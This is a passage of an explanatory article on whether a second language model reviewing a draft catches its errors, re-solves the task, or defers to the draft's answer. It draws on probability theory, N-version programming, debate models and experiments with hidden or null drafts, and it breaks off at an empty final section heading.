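# Does a Second Language Model Catch Errors in a Draft or Defer to It?

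## Drafts, reviewers and the question of deference

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text in reply to text. Many systems now call a model twice for one task. The first call, the writer, drafts an answer, a program or a document. The second call, the reviewer, reads the task and the draft, then gives a verdict, lists errors or writes a new version. The reviewer can be the same model in the same conversation (self-review), the same model in a new conversation (fresh-session review) or a different model (cross-model review).

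People add the second call hoping for detection, in which the reviewer identifies a real error in the draft. The reviewer may instead do the task afresh and replace the draft's answer with its own, which is called re-solving. It may also end with the draft's answer when it would have answered differently without seeing the draft, which is called deference. The term describes a pattern in the outputs and implies no attitude. Deference is harmful when the draft is wrong and helpful when it is right. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of an answer to stay close to a value or structure already on the page.

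### Three forms of review

One problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, can illustrate all three forms. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) print it with a model's attempts in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Christina invites 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come, and each bag costs $2. The correct answer is 12 bags for $24. The draft, by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, took a quarter off the guest list, leaving 12, and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave 9 bags for $18.

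The shortest kind of review is a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer reads the problem and the solution, then reasons step by step before giving its verdict. For the gift bags, the right verdict is "incorrect". This verdict doesn't fix the error, so the system needs a rule for what happens next. In one of the paper's experiments, the writer tried again, up to ten times, until the reviewer accepted an answer.

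A list of errors would have one entry here: the second multiplication removes the absent guests again. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, asked for such lists on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with a location, description, severity and error type for each finding. Detection is easiest to check in this form, since each entry either matches a real defect or does not.

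The third form is a rewritten answer, in this case "$24". In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told their reviewer to look for bugs in a program and return, without explanation, the original if it was correct or an improved version if it was not. The output of such a review does not record what, if anything, the reviewer found wrong.

GPT-3.5 got the gift bag problem right on its second pass but misidentified its original error. Asked to find problems with its answer, it named the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest as the mistake, though the problem itself gives that figure. It then started over, calculated three quarters of 16, and reached the correct answer of $24. A marker who looked only at the final number would record a successful correction and miss the false diagnosis.

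### Four possible outcomes

When a task has a checkable answer, each item falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the draft was right and whether the final answer is right. A repair turns a wrong draft into a right answer, and a spoil turns a right draft into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also give an example of a spoil. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the draft correctly put the cost of 30 days of yogurt at $75. Given the same instruction to find problems, GPT-3.5 reported a nonexistent mistake and halved the total to $37.50.

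The counts below come from *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026). Google's Gemini Flash Lite answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reviewed its answers.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft wrong** | 51 (repairs) | 25 (missed errors) |
| **Draft right** | 106 (kept) | 16 (spoils) |

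The number of right answers after review equals the number before it, plus repairs, minus spoils: 122 + 51 − 16 = 157. Reporting only the net gain of 35 questions therefore hides 67 changes between right and wrong. Sometimes the changes cancel almost completely. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its own answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. It repaired 12.75% of the items and spoiled 13.25%, so accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%.

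The table is an improvement on a single score, but it still does not show whether a reviewer catches errors or defers to the draft. Suppose a writer gets 60 of 100 questions right and 80 are right after review. Reviewer A may have found the mistake in 20 of the 40 wrong drafts and changed nothing else. Reviewer B may have ignored the drafts and solved everything itself, with 30 repairs and 10 spoils. Reviewer C can answer 90 of the questions correctly alone, including all 60 that the writer got right, but on 10 of the other 30 it repeats the draft's wrong answer. All three finish on 80. A and C also have identical tables, with 20 repairs and no spoils, though A detected errors and C deferred to some. A draft-hidden control, in which the reviewer model does the same task without seeing the draft, reveals C's deference because C's score rises to 90.

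Ning and colleagues ran that control, and GPT-5-mini got 151 of the 198 questions right without a draft, only six fewer than it did as a reviewer. It got 38 of the 51 repaired questions right on its own, so it could have made those repairs without finding the errors in the drafts, though this doesn't prove that it did. Of the 16 spoils, 12 were on questions it got wrong on its own, where deferring to the draft would have helped. Of the 25 missed errors, 7 were on questions it answered correctly without a draft. Answers to single questions can change between runs by chance, so these small counts are approximate.

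Judging by the counts, a second model can both catch errors and defer to the draft. In one session, the same reviewer can find a mistake in the first draft, re-solve the second question and copy a wrong answer on the third. It makes more sense to ask how often each of these happens, and on which kinds of item, than to ask, as people often do, whether the model catches errors or defers.

### Why an error survives review

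A missed error has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The reviewer may have been unable to find the error. The task may be too hard for the model, or the model may lack the necessary information. For example, a reviewer that cannot run a program may be unable to see how it fails.

Another possibility is a shared error, which the writer and reviewer would each make when working alone. The worst case is when both reach the same wrong answer, because the draft then matches what the reviewer would have written and nothing looks wrong. This explanation overlaps with the previous one, since a reviewer that answers without seeing the draft will be wrong in either case. Only comparing its wrong answer with the writer's hints at which explanation fits better. Finding that two reviewers miss the same errors doesn't settle the question either. In one of Song's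 comparisons, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the documents, and GPT-5.4, a reviewer from another developer, both missed 65 of 150 deliberately inserted errors. Those 65 may be hard for any model, or these two models may share a weakness.

Last, the reviewer may have deferred to the draft on an item it could have got right alone. This is harmful deference in the strict sense, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* to isolate it. In one, the task was to turn a question into a database query. The small model GPT-4o-mini was both drafter and reviewer, and the reviewer had its own description of the database. The draft was wrong on 92 items. Of these, the reviewer got 75 wrong with or without the draft, 6 right either way, and 11 wrong only when it saw the draft.

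Deference accounts for 11 of the 86 missed errors, about one in eight, so lack of ability was much the larger problem. But the reviewer could do only 17 of the 92 items at all, and it failed 11 of those 17 when shown the wrong draft. A study that reports only one of these results, without its denominator, is easy to misread. The sample is also small and the model is old, so the proportions should not be carried over to current systems.

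### Recall, precision and McNemar's test

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. In the comparison just described, the fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 reported 56 of the 150 planted errors, or 37%. A reviewer can raise its recall by flagging everything, so recall should be read alongside a second measure.

That figure is precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Averaged over all its fresh-session reviews, the same model had a precision of 31.5%, so roughly two in three reports matched nothing Song had planted. Some of those reports may still have been correct, because the scoring counts a real defect that nobody planted as a false alarm, which lowers measured precision.

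Song uses "false positive" to mean a false alarm, but Lu and colleagues use it to mean a missed error. They treat acceptance as the positive result, so a wrong solution that the reviewer passes as correct counts as a false positive.

McNemar's test checks whether two conditions that cover the same items differ by more than chance would explain. It counts only the items on which the conditions disagree. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs without running them, Xiang and colleagues counted 21 repairs and 6 spoils on 116 tasks. If review were as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 times in 1,000. Claude Opus 4.7, reviewing its own programs, repaired 3 and spoiled 3. That is no evidence of an effect, but with so few disagreements it is also only weak evidence that there is none. Even a decisive result would show only that review changed the score, not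 how the reviewer arrived at its repairs.

### From self-correction to a second reviewer

Research on the subject began with models that revised their own work. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the hope that this would work to the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. The best-known early method is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model writes a draft, comments on it and uses the comments to revise it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model comments that this is slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses the formula. The method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

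Mathematics was an exception to the average gain. The gain there was between zero and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the instances was that everything looked good. The method did well when a draft could be made more readable, engaging or complete, but when a draft contained a definite mistake, the feedback step usually failed to find it.

Some earlier studies had used the known right answer to decide when to stop revising, which made it impossible to spoil a correct draft. When Huang and colleagues removed that help, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. They also objected to comparing methods that use different numbers of responses, because extra attempts can improve a score without any criticism. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, a debate among copies of a model scored 83.0%,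 while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2%.

The paper's title no longer describes current models. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and found that self-correction improved accuracy in most cases, especially on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. On those puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. They did not test a second attempt with the first answer hidden, so the gains could come from checking or from trying again.

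Researchers meanwhile turned to the question of who does the reviewing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave one reason to review a draft outside the conversation that produced it. A model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but not when it appeared in the model's own turn. Across 14 open models, accuracy on such inserted errors was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared as the model's own. The effect was much smaller for natural mistakes. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when these were presented as someone else's text.

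A review in a new session still comes from the same model. Lu and colleagues found that models which are better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, which is a reason to use a reviewer from a different family. Song notes that coding assistants already include tools for such reviews, but Xiang and colleagues found that a reviewer from another developer can lower a score as well as raise it. The new reviewer may have different blind spots, but it may also be better or worse at the task. If it is better, a higher final score could again come from re-solving the task.

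## What probability theory implies about a second reviewer

Probability theory shows how much a second reviewer could add. It can't establish whether a particular reviewer catches errors or defers to the draft, but it shows which quantities an experiment has to measure to find out.

### The accounting identity

Suppose the writer and the reviewer answer the same items separately. Let e be the writer's error rate, r the reviewer's error rate, and p the fraction of items both get wrong. Then only the writer is wrong on a fraction e − p of the items, and only the reviewer is wrong on a fraction r − p.

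Now let the reviewer read the draft, and assume for simplicity that it ends with either the draft's answer or the answer it would have given alone. Where only the writer was wrong, the reviewer replaces the draft on a share a of the items, and each replacement is a repair. Where only the reviewer was wrong, it replaces the draft on a share b, and each replacement is a spoil. The gain in accuracy, repairs minus spoils, is therefore

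a(e − p) − b(r − p).

*Who Should Verify* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives this formula for a team that adopts only some of a reviewer's changes. In that paper, r is the reviewer's error rate after reading the draft. Here r is its error rate when working alone, so a and b measure how much reading the draft discouraged the reviewer from changing it. The gain is e − r for a reviewer that re-solves everything (a = b = 1) and zero for one that always defers (a = b = 0).

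In a hypothetical set of 100 drafts, 20 are wrong. The reviewer, answering the same questions without seeing the drafts, also gets 20 wrong, and 12 of these are shared errors. That leaves 8 wrong drafts where the reviewer's own answer was right, and 8 correct drafts where its own answer was wrong. After reading the drafts, the reviewer repairs 5 of the 8 wrong drafts and spoils 2 of the 8 correct ones.

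| Working alone | Items | Drafts replaced | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Only the writer wrong | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rose from 80 to 83 because the reviewer deferred selectively. It kept 6 of the 8 correct drafts on items it would have got wrong alone, but only 3 of the 8 wrong drafts on items it would have got right alone. Accuracy would have stayed at 80 if the reviewer had kept half of each group, re-solved every item, or always deferred. How often a reviewer defers is therefore weak evidence of whether the deference does harm.

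A weaker reviewer has to be more selective about which drafts it changes. If it got 30 wrong alone, with the same 12 shared, it could spoil 18 correct drafts instead of 8. At the same rates, it would repair 5 drafts and spoil 4.5 on average, a net gain of only 0.5.

Shared errors also limit the final score. With 12 shared errors in 100 items, no rule for choosing between the two models' answers can score above 88. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 items (20% of 20%), and the limit would be 96.

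Real reviewers don't follow the simplifying assumption exactly. In the counts from Ning, Li and Yu given earlier, when the two models answered separately, there were 45 questions that only Gemini Flash Lite got wrong, and GPT-5-mini repaired 38 of them as reviewer. There were 16 that only GPT-5-mini got wrong, and it spoiled 12 of them. The formula therefore gives a gain of 26, but the actual gain was 35. The other nine come from 13 repairs on questions that both models had got wrong, less 4 spoils on questions that both had got right. Reading a wrong draft may sometimes have helped GPT-5-mini find the right answer, but chance variation between runs would produce the same kind of surplus.

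A reviewer's solo score is a poor guide to a and b. Bui and Mai compared two reviewers that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed the same third model's answers, of which 786 were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 98 repairs and 122 spoils, which left 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini made 93 repairs and 66 spoils, which left 813 correct. It finished 51 questions ahead because it made 56 fewer spoils, despite making 5 fewer repairs.

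### Telling good drafts from bad, and being ready to object

A reviewer may miss errors because it can't tell wrong drafts from right ones, or because it rarely objects to anything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It models the reviewer as giving each draft a suspicion score and objecting when the score passes a threshold. Wrong drafts score higher on average, but some right drafts score higher than some wrong ones.

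Two rates are enough to estimate both properties. The hit rate H is the share of wrong drafts to which the reviewer objects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right drafts to which it objects. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of draft apart. The threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a higher value means more reluctance to object.

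Consider three reviewers that only accept or reject, each with 20 wrong drafts and 80 right ones:

| | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Readier | 10 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Undiscerning | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.7 |

The reluctant reviewer and the undiscerning one both miss 15 of 20 errors, the first because it seldom rejects a draft and the second because it is poor at telling right drafts from wrong ones. The readier reviewer has no better judgement than the reluctant one, but it finds twice as many errors because it rejects more drafts. That doesn't necessarily make it more useful, since some reluctance helps when most drafts are right. If every rejected wrong draft were repaired and every rejected right draft spoiled, the reluctant reviewer would repair five and spoil two, a net gain of three, while the readier one would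 repair ten and spoil eight, a net gain of two.

Deference can come from a low d′ or a high threshold for flagging errors. A persuasive justification may lower d′ by making a wrong draft look sound. Seeing any finished answer may instead raise the threshold, so that the reviewer can still tell wrong drafts from correct ones but flags fewer drafts. An instruction to be more critical could plausibly fix the second problem, but if it only lowers the threshold, the reviewer will flag more correct drafts as well as more wrong ones.

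With repairs as hits and spoils as false alarms, Bui and Mai's counts give GPT-5.4-mini a d′ of about 1.2 and a threshold of 0.8, while Haiku 4.5 has a d′ of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore more reluctant to change a draft and better at choosing which drafts to change.

Those estimates are rough, because a repair is a stricter event than a hit. A reviewer that rejects a wrong draft but substitutes another wrong answer scores a hit without a repair, while any change to a right draft counts as a spoil. In another of Bui and Mai's experiments, one version of a small model checked answers to four-option questions about forecast errors. It repaired 79 of 358 wrong drafts (22%) and spoiled 65 of 154 right ones (42%). Taken as hits and false alarms, these rates would put its judgement below chance, even though 14 more answers were right after its review. Separating the two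 properties properly requires an explicit verdict on each draft as well as a final answer.

### How much a second pair of eyes adds

Similar arithmetic applies when two reviewers look for errors in one document. Write r1 and r2 for their recalls (not to be confused with the error rate r above). If they find errors independently, together they find

r1 + r2 − r1r2.

Two reviewers who each find 60% of the errors in a draft would together find 84% if their misses were independent. If they miss exactly the same errors, the total stays at 60%.

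Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explained why the independent figure is usually too high for repeated use of one method. The probability that a fault escapes a given method varies from fault to fault. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy error in a document and a 30% chance of finding each hard one. If half the errors are easy and half are hard, its average recall is 60%. In two separate passes it misses an easy error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a hard one 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). On average 25% of the errors survive, so the combined recall is 75% instead of the independent figure of 84%. A miss on the first pass suggests that the error is hard, which makes a miss on the second pass more likely.

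The share of errors that both reviewers miss equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across errors. When the same method is used twice, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative, so the share missed is never below that product. The covariance can be negative when the methods differ. For example, suppose the first reviewer finds hard errors 30% of the time and easy ones 90% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Each error would then escape both with probability 0.07, and together they would find 93%.

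This is the theoretical case for a different kind of reviewer. It depends on how the two reviewers' weaknesses overlap, and using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee that the covariance is negative, or even small. The derivation also assumes that, for any given error, whether one reviewer catches it doesn't affect whether the other does. This assumption is reasonable for two fresh sessions that don't see each other's findings, but it fails if the second reviewer reads the first one's report.

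False alarms add up in the same way. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound passages, and do so independently, together they will wrongly flag 19%.

### N-version programming

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

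Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent. They defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

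The discrepancy seems small with coins, but it can be large when failures are rare. For one hypothetical spread of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it would take seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also showed that on inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

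Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of cases. But more than one version failed on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight versions failed together. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 cases with multiple failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption.

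The mistakes behind these failures were often understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases.

Knight and Leveson's result covers one small application. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, later showed that requiring teams to use different methods reduces joint failures, and in theory can make them rarer than if the versions failed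 independently. Language models have since revived the idea by making code cheap to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun generating many versions from one specification.

The programmers in the experiment never saw each other's work, so deference can't explain their coincident failures. When a reviewer repeats a writer's mistake, the match alone is therefore not evidence that the draft influenced the reviewer. Later experiments have measured how strongly errors coincide between language models, and the rate at which a particular pair's errors coincide is the baseline for judging deference in that pair.

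### A signal one can ignore

Decision theory offers a different kind of benchmark, the value-of-information theorem, by which free evidence can't lower a rational decision-maker's expected result. I. J. Good made the argument famous in 1967, though Janina Hosiasson had proved its central result in 1931. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) covers the theorem and its generalisations at length.

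The proof starts with the decision-maker's best choice before seeing a signal. That choice is still available afterward, and the decision-maker departs from it only when another choice has a higher expected value given the signal. Averaged over all possible signals, the expected value of the decision is therefore at least as high as it was without the signal.

To apply the theorem to review, we need a control in which the reviewer answers without seeing the draft. A reviewer that scores 80% without drafts could also score 80% with them by keeping its own answers. If it scores 75% with drafts, it did not freely ignore the ones that hurt its accuracy. Gong and colleagues apply this reasoning to their experiments by defining the value of a message as accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it. They interpret a negative value as a failure of what they call free disposal.

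The theorem concerns averages, so a draft can still mislead an ideal reviewer on single items. Suppose a question has two options, the reviewer is 55% confident of its own answer, and the writer is right 80% of the time. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the reviewer's answer has only a 23% chance of being right, so the reviewer should switch, although it will sometimes abandon a correct answer. Even an ideal reviewer would therefore show some overrides of correct answers, such as those Gong and colleagues measured, and would do worse with drafts than without them on any set of items chosen because the draft was wrong. Only a loss across all items, larger than chance would explain, conflicts with the theorem.

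Such a loss has two possible explanations. The reviewer may be unable to ignore the draft. A language model computes each word of its reply from everything in its input, and nothing in that process guarantees that it can answer as if the draft were absent. Alternatively, the reviewer may be able to ignore the draft but overrate the writer. The theorem guarantees a gain only when the gain is calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities, so a reviewer that believes a writer is right 90% of the time, when it is right only 60% of the time, can lose by trusting it. Better information about the writer's record might fix only the second problem.

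Philosophers also dispute when the theorem applies. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, roughly those who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Practical limits matter more for review. Apart from the draft, the reviewer's information and effort must be the same in both runs, or the comparison will measure something besides the draft's effect.

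### Expected gains from debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, study debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again, for a few rounds. They prove that, under certain conditions, the debate does not change each model's expected accuracy.

In their mathematical model, each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing its neighbours' answers (its own included), it adds one to an answer's weight for each neighbour that chose it. Let q be the agent's probability of answering correctly, S its total weight and n the number of answers it sees. If the average q among its neighbours equals its own, it expects to see nq correct answers, and its new expected probability is

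(Sq + nq) / (S + n) = q.

For instance, if the right answer has a weight of 3 and a wrong one has a weight of 2, q is 0.6. If an agent then sees five answers, q rises to 0.8 if all five are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong. On average, three of the five are right, so the expected value of q stays at 0.6. This makes q a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates drift towards or away from the truth, but these drifts cancel out on average.

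The condition on neighbours holds when identical agents all see one another. It also holds when each agent sees only its own previous answer, a setup Choi and colleagues describe as effectively iterative self-refinement. The theorem therefore predicts no average gain from self-review, but Stav and colleagues found gains on logic puzzles. The prediction probably fails there because the theorem assumes that agents only count answers and never check the reasoning behind them.

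The condition fails if the writer and reviewer differ in ability. Under the same update rule, a reviewer with total weight S and probability q of being right, after reading one draft from a writer with probability w, moves to (Sq + w)/(S + 1), which lies between q and w. For example, a 90% reviewer with a total weight of 1 would fall to 75% on average after reading one draft from a 60% writer. A reviewer that cannot check the draft therefore becomes less accurate after reading a weaker writer's work and more accurate after reading a stronger writer's.

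The paper's experiments fit the theorem reasonably well. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an average individual accuracy of 72.1% across seven benchmarks. A majority vote over their first answers scored 76.9%. Debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers scored 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round. A larger 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results on the two benchmarks tried, but these models are all old, and the averages may not stay flat for current ones.

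Choi and colleagues also tried to break the symmetry. When they locked in each right answer as soon as an agent produced it, the five-round average rose from about 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answers, so the gain shows how much perfect detection would help. Two variants that can be used without knowing the answers favoured the majority's answer. They improved on ordinary debate but averaged lower than a plain majority vote.

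Later papers mostly accept the martingale theorem but change its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by a confidence score and proves that expected accuracy then drifts upwards if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent adds a private critique of what it has read, and expected accuracy again drifts upwards if training has aligned that critique with the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theorem alongside a rival theory, in which one response strongly consistent with the correct idea raises expected accuracy in the next round. These proofs all depend on a signal that favours right answers over wrong ones. For a reviewer, that signal is the ability to tell good drafts from bad, and it is still an open question whether a second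 model has that ability.

The theorem is also hard to apply to open-ended work, because it assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that it therefore doesn't apply to creative writing, where debate may improve quality. Choi and colleagues think the framework can extend to such tasks by grouping similar answers. In their one test, which used a small model to summarise news, quality scores barely changed between rounds, but this is thin support for a general claim. The theorem is most useful as a null hypothesis, which is how *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats it before reporting debates that depart from it.

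### What only data can settle

None of these results gives the values of p, a and b for a particular pair of models. If the writer and the reviewer each get 20% of items wrong alone, their rate of shared error can be anywhere from zero to 20%. The accounting formula allows no change in accuracy if that rate is 20%, but if it is zero, the change can range from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 20, depending on a and b. Finding p requires both models' separate answers to the same items, and finding a and b requires the reviewer's answers with and without the draft.

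Detecting errors in a draft and re-solving the problem can produce identical repair rates, spoil rates and values of d′, so even together these measures can't show which one the reviewer did. To tell them apart, an experiment has to control what the reviewer sees or check the errors it reports against errors known to be in the draft.

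## Experiments that hide the draft or replace it with a blank one

Hiding the draft also changes the reviewer's instruction, because a model can't be asked to review an answer that isn't there. Ning and colleagues separated these two changes with a null draft, a placeholder that has the form of a draft but no useful content.

### Four conditions and three effects

They put each question through four conditions:

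- Writer alone: the writer answers the question.
- Real draft: the reviewer reads the question and the writer's draft, with an instruction to identify any errors and give its own best answer.
- Draft hidden: the reviewer answers the question directly, using the writer's prompt.
- Null draft: the reviewer gets the same review instruction, but with a placeholder instead of the writer's draft.

For multiple-choice questions, the placeholder contained two vague reasons and an arbitrary answer letter. For programming problems, it was a stub of valid Python code that does nothing.

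The gain from review is the real-draft score minus the writer's score. Adding and subtracting the two control scores splits this gain into three parts:

real draft − writer alone = (draft hidden − writer alone) + (null draft − draft hidden) + (real draft − null draft)

Ning and colleagues call these parts the re-solving, scaffold and content effects. The re-solving effect is the difference between the two models when both work directly from the question. The scaffold effect comes from the review instruction and the shape of a draft, and the content effect comes from the writer's actual work. The three effects always add up to the total because the control scores cancel, so their adding up is not evidence that each one measures what its name suggests.

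In pair 1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini reviewed them. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them. The tasks were the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, an expert-level test across many disciplines), and 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Scores are percentages, and effects are in percentage points.

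| Task | Pair | Writer alone | Real draft | Draft hidden | Null draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | 2 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE | 1 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE | 2 | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
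| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

All six re-solving effects are statistically significant. The scaffold and content effects are significant only on LiveCodeBench.

### Multiple choice: the reviewer could do it alone

GPT-4o-mini answered 66 GPQA questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash's review raised that to 173, a gain of 107. With the drafts hidden, Gemini got 178 right, so the re-solving effect is 178 − 66 = 112 questions. Giving Gemini null drafts raised its score to 179, a scaffold effect of +1. Replacing the null drafts with real ones lowered its score to 173, a content effect of −6. The three effects add up to the gain of 107.

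The re-solving effect is therefore slightly larger than the total gain. The content effect comes from 14 questions: Gemini got 4 right only with the real draft and 10 right only with the null draft. Chance often produces a split that uneven (p = 0.18), so the real drafts had no clear effect in either direction. Sending the questions straight to Gemini would have scored slightly higher without needing a draft.

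The counts for single questions are consistent with this. Gemini repaired 110 of the 132 wrong drafts, and it got 105 of those 110 questions right with the draft hidden. For the 22 drafts it failed to repair, it got 9 of the questions right with the draft hidden, and 6 of those 9 right with the null draft too. Those 6 are the most likely cases of harmful deference. Confirming this would require checking that Gemini's wrong answer matched the writer's, and repeating the runs to rule out chance.

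### Code: a weak draft can be worse than an empty one

On LiveCodeBench, both reviewers solved fewer problems when given the writer's draft than when given an empty stub. GPT-5-mini solved 76 problems only with the stub and 43 only with the draft. For Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 127 and 44.

Ning and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the draft's structure. A multiple-choice draft contains a letter and two short reasons, which a strong reviewer can easily discard. A program contains function signatures, input handling and many other decisions, and a reviewer that edits it may keep the bad ones. In one of their examples, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile input handling and failed, although it had solved the same problem from the stub. This is a weaker form of deference than copying an answer, because the final program can differ from the draft and still fail for the same reason.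 Ning and colleagues supported their explanation with examples but did not measure how much of each draft the reviewer kept.

The harm grew with problem difficulty. For GPT-5-mini, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. This was partly because the writer failed more often on hard problems, so the reviewer received more wrong drafts. But the loss per 100 wrong drafts also rose, from roughly 2 problems on the easy set to 6 on the medium set and 8 on the hard set.

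### What an average can hide

A content effect near zero can mean that drafts make no difference, or that good drafts help about as much as bad ones harm. We can check which by sorting the published counts by whether the draft was right. Each cell below gives the number of questions the reviewer got right only with the real draft, then the number it got right only with the null draft.

| Task | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Right drafts |
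|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini | 11 / 5 | 5 / 2 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 / 9 | 1 / 1 |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini | 33 / 34 | 11 / 2 |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | 25 / 41 | 8 / 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 31 / 66 | 12 / 10 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash | 44 / 125 | 0 / 2 |

On code, nearly all of the harm came from wrong drafts. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash lost 16 questions net on wrong drafts and gained 5 on right ones, so its average effect is small partly because the gains offset some of the losses. GPT-5-mini shows no such pattern on GPQA, where it did slightly better with the real draft even when the draft was wrong.

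Some of these changes are noise. Ning and colleagues also swapped the models' roles, so every model answered the direct prompt twice. The two totals differed by up to 1.6 points, which gives a rough measure of the noise, though answers to individual questions may have changed more often than this difference shows.

### Strong drafts and weak reviewers

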